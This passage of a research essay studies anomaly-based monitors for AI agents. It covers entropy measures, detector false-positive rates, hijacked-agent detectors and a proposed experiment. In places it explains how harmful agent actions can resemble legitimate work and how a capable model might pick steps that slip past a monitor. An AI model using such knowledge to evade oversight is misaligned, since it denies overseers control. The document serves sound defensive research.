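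Novelty may still set off the detector. Keenan and colleagues also tested a modified version on pictures unlike an image model's training data, and it distinguished these from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90. They count this as a success because they want to detect many kinds of abnormal processing. For a general agent, the same sensitivity could cause more false alarms about new but legitimate work.

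The method also requires a lot of computation and access to the model's weights. Scoring one output of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 26 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, a company with 100,000 runs a day would keep 30 processors busy even if it scored only one output per run. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs less computation, then applying this method only to the cases that monitor flags.

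One promising way to separate novelty from misbehaviour is to map how similarly a model processes different inputs. When this was tried on an image model, unfamiliar pictures formed groups separate from ordinary pictures and from those containing a hidden trigger that made the model misclassify them. A monitor might therefore be able to sort its alarms into kinds, so that staff could investigate a few examples of each instead of every alarm. The evidence comes from one small model, and someone would still have to find out which groups were harmless.

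## Can a tradeoff between generality and monitorability be measured?

The tradeoff can probably be measured, but most published evidence covers only one side of it at a time. Some studies measure how regular an agent's behaviour is, and others measure how detectors perform on more or less regular data. A direct test would give the same model an increasingly wide range of work and count the false alarms. Fewer than a thousand runs per agent could reveal a large effect, but showing that a monitor is accurate enough for everyday use would take about 30,000 runs with no false alarms.

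### Splitting an agent's variety into two parts

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. Let $B$ be an agent's behaviour in one run, for instance its sequence of tool calls, and let $p(b)$ be the share of runs in which it does $b$. The entropy of $B$, in bits, is

$$H(B) = -\sum_b p(b)\,\log_2 p(b).$$

An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0 bits. One that chooses evenly among eight behaviours has an entropy of 3 bits, and each doubling of the number of behaviours adds one bit.

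Now let $T$ be the assigned task. The conditional entropy $H(B \mid T)$ is the average entropy that remains when the monitor knows the task. The mutual information $I(B;T)$ is the amount by which knowing the task reduces the entropy. Therefore

$$H(B) = I(B;T) + H(B \mid T).$$

Suppose the invoice agent follows its standard sequence of calls in 90% of runs and a variant in the other 10%. The office agent has 16 equally common tasks, each with its own standard sequence and variant, in the same proportions. The last two rows of the table show what might happen if the company gave the office agent a new model.

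| Agent | Total, $H(B)$ | Due to the task, $I(B;T)$ | Within a task, $H(B \mid T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Office agent | 4.47 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Office agent, model that uses the variant in 1% of runs | 4.08 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Office agent, model that uses the variant in 50% of runs | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The office agent is far less predictable than the invoice agent, but only to a monitor that isn't given the task. The same is true of the general agent in the earlier example with ten types of action. Of its 3 bits of uncertainty, 2 come from not knowing which task it is doing, and 1 remains once the task is known.

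Generality raises the part of the sequence entropy that is due to the task. That part can't exceed the entropy of the tasks themselves, which is 4 bits for 16 equally common tasks, and it is below that limit if different tasks use the same sequences. Capability could raise or lower the within-task part, because a better model may make fewer failed attempts but also be able to do the job in more ways.

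Entropy is a poor substitute for a false-positive rate, though. An agent that chooses evenly among 1,024 familiar behaviours has 10 bits of entropy and never does anything new. Another agent might repeat one routine in 99% of its runs and pick at random from a million other behaviours in the remaining 1%. Its entropy is about 0.28 bits, but a monitor that flags everything new would have a false-positive rate of nearly 1%, which is far too high when misbehaviour is rare. The entropy calculation also leaves out misbehaviour, so two agents with the same entropy can differ greatly in how much their ordinary work resembles theft.

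### Are detectors more accurate on regular behaviour?

Maxion and Tan (2000), in *Benchmarking Anomaly-Based Detection Systems*, used artificial sequences of events and found that a detector's performance varied with the regularity of the data. They measured regularity by conditional entropy, here the uncertainty about the next event given the previous ones. The same detector may therefore work well in one setting and badly in another.

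Lee and Xiang, in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (2001), looked for the same relationship in more realistic data, starting with the sendmail records that Forrest and colleagues collected. They trained a classifier to predict the last system call in sequences of 3 to 19 calls from the calls before it. Conditional entropy fell as the sequences got longer and was very small by a length of six or seven. The classifier's error rate on normal data followed the same trend. It made many more errors on records of attacks, and with sequences longer than six calls, the error rates for normal and attack records fell into separate ranges.

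An operator could therefore use conditional entropy to estimate how predictable an agent's work is before building a monitor, which takes much less work than building several monitors and comparing them. But Lee and Xiang describe the effect of regularity on false alarms as indirect, because they recommend raising an alarm only when a whole record contains many wrong predictions.

They also studied four days of simulated traffic on a military network. Monday's connections had an entropy of 5.8 bits, equivalent to about 55 equally common kinds of connection. Dividing the records by destination computer reduced the average entropy within each group to 3.1 bits, or about nine kinds, and dividing them again by type of service reduced it to 2.6 bits. Detectors trained on the divided data made far fewer errors on normal traffic, although conditional entropy did not track the error rate as closely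 as it had for sendmail.

Dividing traffic by destination resembles giving an agent a separate baseline for each task. But the destination is part of the connection record, so dividing by it was bound to reduce the entropy. Unlike a task label that the agent can't alter, the destination can be chosen by an intruder.

Lee and Xiang's measure of the difference between two sets of data could help operators track drift. If $x$ is a sequence, $y$ is its beginning, and $p$ and $q$ are the distributions in the new and old data, the relative conditional entropy is

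$$\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{q(x \mid y)}.$$

The measure is 0 when the training and test sets have the same sequential patterns. In a second set of sendmail data, the training and test portions differed more for incoming mail than for outgoing mail. The classifier also made clearly more errors on the test portion than on the training portion for incoming mail, but not for outgoing mail.

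The formula gives an infinite result when an agent does something completely new, because $q$ is then 0. An engineer can give unseen sequences a small placeholder probability, but the size of the measured change then depends partly on the probability chosen.

### How regular are AI agents?

Repeating the same request shows how much an agent's behaviour varies within a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email, looking up the sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

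To compare two tool sequences, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches, reads and sends, and another searches, reads twice and sends, the similarity is 0.75. Yagubyan scored arguments, the inputs the agent gives each tool, by the share that two runs have in common. The average similarity was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments.

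| Model | Similarity of tool sequences | Similarity of arguments | Distinct sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

A monitor that tracks only the order of tool calls would classify most of these runs as familiar. But some of the most harmful actions, such as emailing salary figures to a thief, differ from ordinary ones only in their arguments. Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign because it didn't predict whether a task succeeded. With so much harmless variation, a monitor could still miss a harmful address.

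Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggests that checking only those steps could save effort. That might work for detecting unreliable runs, but it would miss a theft in the last step.

Vague requests made agents less consistent. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", average similarity was 0.79 for tool sequences and 0.52 for arguments, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on the other tasks. Generality could therefore also raise the within-task part of entropy if people give general agents vaguer instructions. The size of this effect is uncertain because only four of the 19 tasks were ambiguous.

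These results show no sign that stronger models are less regular. The least consistent model in its choice of tools was Llama 3.3 70B, which was not the strongest of the six, and GPT-4.1-mini was at least as consistent as the larger GPT-4.1. The more consistent combinations of model and task succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 61% for the less consistent ones. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because harder tasks could cause both more failures and more variation. All six models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

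In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that distinguish one model from another. They analysed 27,803 trajectories from 80 models on 12 task types, adjusting for the task type and the software that ran the agent. They tested 318 features, including how often an agent plans and what kinds of words it uses. Of these, 179 were stable when a model repeated the same type of task. Of those 179, 118 were also stable across task types, and 79 of the 118 also distinguished between models.

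A monitor could use habits like these as a baseline for work an agent has never done before. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 states a plan at almost every step, whereas GPT-5.1 tends to plan once or not at all. If an agent's habits suddenly changed, a different model might be running it. But a feature could pass the last test even if 90% of its variation was between runs of the same model, so a single run can differ greatly from the model's average. An agent could also do something harmful, such as stealing the payroll, without changing how it plans.

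The habits also change between generations of models. Newer models tended to score higher on planning (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and lower on a trait that Zhao and colleagues call "responsible" (−0.68), which mostly reflects words like "we" and "please". A company would have to relearn this baseline whenever it changed models. Even the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, already have successors.

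*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) defines separate entropies for an agent's actions, tools and whole trajectories. In 72 synthetic runs, an agent that always answered directly had a trajectory entropy of 0, while one that planned first had 1.8 bits. These runs only check that the measures respond as expected to patterns Arigbabu already knew.

The test with real models had six runs, three in each of two software frameworks. Both frameworks had identical action, tool and trajectory entropies because the software recorded every run as the same five planning steps. So entropy can depend on how a company records behaviour as much as on what the agent does.

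Small samples also limit how high an entropy estimate can go. Ten runs can contain at most ten different trajectories, so the usual estimate can't exceed $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. With three runs, the limit is 1.6 bits. An agent that never did the same thing twice would look only moderately varied in experiments this small.

### New tasks and new tools

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests this more directly. It evaluates detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over, including on tasks that were missing from the training data. New tasks made little difference. A detector that only counted how often the agent used each tool had an AUROC of 0.788 on new tasks and 0.777 in the standard test.

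But the new tasks used the same tools as the old ones. A detector's AUROC fell as the researchers hid more of the 103 tool names it had learned. They also cite another detector, MCPShield, whose AUROC from tool-name data fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the training and test sets had no tasks in common.

New tools may therefore impair detection more than new tasks do, at least for detectors that rely on tool names. This evidence only partly tests the erosion argument. The tool-counting detector learns from labelled examples of hijacked runs, so it isn't strictly anomaly-based. A stable AUROC also doesn't rule out a large increase in false alarms, as in the earlier example of airline and retail runs.

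### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is a proposal, and its example numbers are invented. It first varies the range of an agent's work while keeping the model the same, then varies the model while keeping the range of work the same.

1. Set up four agents with the same model and the same tools, and assign them 1, 4, 16 and 64 kinds of task.
2. Fit a baseline to legitimate runs of each agent.
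3. Plant the same misbehaviour in some runs of every agent, and set each monitor's threshold so that it catches 80% of those runs.
4. Give every agent legitimate work of kinds that are missing from all four baselines, and measure the false-positive rate. Measure it separately on familiar work.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a monitor that can also read the assigned task.
6. Repeat everything with other models, using the agent with 16 kinds of task.

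The main graph would plot the false-positive rate on new kinds of task against the number of kinds in the baseline, with one line for the monitor that has information about the task and one for the monitor that doesn't.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| False positives rise with breadth only when the monitor doesn't know the task | Generality makes oversight harder, but the task record restores what the monitor needs |
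| False positives rise with breadth for both monitors | The task record isn't enough, or the monitor uses it badly |
| False positives don't rise with breadth | A broader baseline doesn't make this monitor worse at judging new work |
| False positives change with the model | Capability or some other difference between models matters, separately from breadth |

New kinds of work have no history, so the monitor in step 5 would have to use the wording of a request to determine which steps are suitable, as Advani's detector does.

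The experiment should report results for new and familiar work separately because breadth could have two opposing effects. A broad agent does new things more often, but a monitor that has learned from varied work may be less likely to flag them. In the earlier calculation, the office agent's false-positive rate was 12.4% because 20% of its legitimate runs were new and the monitor flagged 60% of those. If learning from varied work cut that 60% to 3%, the false-positive rate would fall to about 1%, slightly below the invoice agent's 1.1%. The experiment would measure how often the monitor flags new work, and a company could use its own usage logs to measure how often new work arrives.

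Poor results from one detector can't establish a tradeoff, because a better detector might do well with the same information. The experimenters should also train a classifier on labelled examples of the planted misbehaviour and test it on runs left out of its training. If the classifier can separate the broad agent's runs with misbehaviour from those without it and the anomaly detector can't, the record contains enough information and the anomaly detector is failing to use it. If both fail, the two kinds of run may overlap, though a better classifier might find a difference.

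Researchers who study models' written reasoning also use the word "monitorability". In 2025 and 2026, they measured it by how well someone reading the reasoning could detect misbehaviour or other facts about what the model did. Their scores don't depend on a baseline of normal behaviour, so they don't measure how well anomaly detection would work.

### How many runs would the experiment need?

If a monitor's false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ independent legitimate runs set off no alarms is

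$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-nf}.$$

If the false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no alarms in $n$ harmless runs falls to 5% when $nf$ is about 3. After $n$ such runs without an alarm, the experimenters can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A company needs a rate of roughly 0.01% if one run in 10,000 is harmful and it wants half its alarms to be real. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless runs without an alarm.

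One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and two would raise it to about 63,000. To pass reliably, a monitor also needs an actual false-alarm rate well below 0.01%. At 0.005%, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a false alarm.

Only the flagged runs would need checking, to confirm that each was legitimate. A few unnoticed bad runs among the other 30,000 would hardly change the false-positive rate.

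The runs may also not be independent, which is a harder problem. Suppose the 30,000 runs cover 300 kinds of task, and the monitor tends to flag either all the runs of a given kind or none of them. The experiment then has only about 300 independent observations, so zero alarms would show only that the monitor flags fewer than 1% of new kinds of task. Showing that it flags fewer than 0.01% would require about 30,000 kinds of task, which is probably impractical.

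Detecting a tradeoff takes much less data than proving that a monitor is good enough. Today's agent detectors flag 3% to 10% of familiar legitimate work. If a detector flagged 3% of a narrow agent's legitimate runs and 6% of a broad agent's, about 750 independent runs of each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The experiment also needs enough misbehaving runs to set the threshold accurately. With 200 such runs, a threshold meant to catch 80% of misbehaviour could easily catch 75% or 85%. If an agent's legitimate and harmful runs overlap heavily, a five-point difference could greatly change the number of false alarms.

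### Creating harmless surprises

The experiment needs legitimate work that looks new, and an existing set of altered tasks could provide some. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started with tasks that agents perform by typing commands. They found an assumption behind a successful solution and changed the environment so that the assumption no longer held, but kept the instruction and the test of success the same. For example, an agent might expect to save a file in a folder that has become read-only.

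The evaluation sets contain 345 pairs of original and altered tasks. An altered task was kept only if the original solution failed on it, a revised solution worked, and a capable model succeeded in at least one attempt. An experimenter could fit a monitor's baseline to runs of the original tasks, then count how many successful runs of the altered tasks the monitor flags.

These pairs would make a useful contrast with new kinds of task because both versions have the same request, so knowing the request can't help the monitor anticipate the change. If the task record works as the entropy calculation implies, it should prevent many false alarms on new kinds of task but far fewer on altered versions of familiar ones.

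One difficulty is that agents often fail the altered tasks. On one of the three evaluation sets, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 64.5% to 23.6%. If the experimenters kept every successful run, the weaker model's runs would come mostly from the easier changes. To compare models fairly, they would have to use only the pairs that all the models can solve.

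A run can also succeed by illegitimate means. Singh and colleagues accept restoring write access to the read-only folder as a way to adapt, but at a company, someone may have locked the folder on purpose. The experimenters would need to decide in advance which workarounds the agent may use. Otherwise they might count a justified alarm as a false positive.

The set is also small for this purpose. Even if the monitor flagged none of the 345 altered tasks, the rule of three would show only that its false-positive rate on such changes was below about 0.9%.

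### Other reasons why false alarms might rise

Broad agents may receive longer tasks, which give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of calls, independently of one another, it will flag about 0.5% of runs with five calls and 4.9% of runs with 50, even if the longer runs contain nothing new. Experimenters should compare runs of similar length and report false alarms per call as well as per run.

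The effect of adding tools could also be mistaken for the effect of adding tasks, because companies often add both at once. The proposed experiment avoids this by giving every agent the same tools. A second version could keep the tasks the same and add tools, to test whether new tools really cause more trouble for monitoring than new tasks.

The amount of data per task also matters. If each baseline contains 10,000 runs, an agent with one kind of task has 10,000 runs of it, while an agent with 64 kinds has only about 156 of each. The broad agent's monitor might do worse simply because it has too few examples of each task. Repeating the experiment with 500 runs of every kind of task would remove this difference, but the broadest agent would then need 32,000 runs.

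Mell, Hu and colleagues, in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), describe problems that would also arise in testing agents. An intrusion detector can have a different false-positive rate on every network, and there is no "standard" network on which to test it. There is no standard office agent either, so a result from one company might not hold at another. They also warn testers to measure detections and false alarms at the same settings, since almost any detector can be tuned to look good on one measure.

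They point out that a detector's measured success depends largely on which attacks the testers choose. The proposed experiment sets every monitor to catch 80% of the misbehaviour, so the choice of attacks would affect the false-positive rate instead. If the planted misbehaviour were blatant, every monitor could catch it with hardly any false alarms, and the experiment would miss a real tradeoff. If it looked exactly like paying an ordinary invoice, even the narrow agent's monitor would fail.

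The experimenters should therefore plant several kinds of misbehaviour and report the results for each separately. Some should use actions that none of the agents' work involves, and others should use actions that become routine only as an agent's work broadens, such as reading the payroll table. If the erosion argument is right, the effect should be largest for the second group.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to script the harmful steps or give the model a harmful goal and let it choose the steps. Scripted steps are the same for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. But a more capable model might choose steps that blend in better, and a scripted test would miss that.
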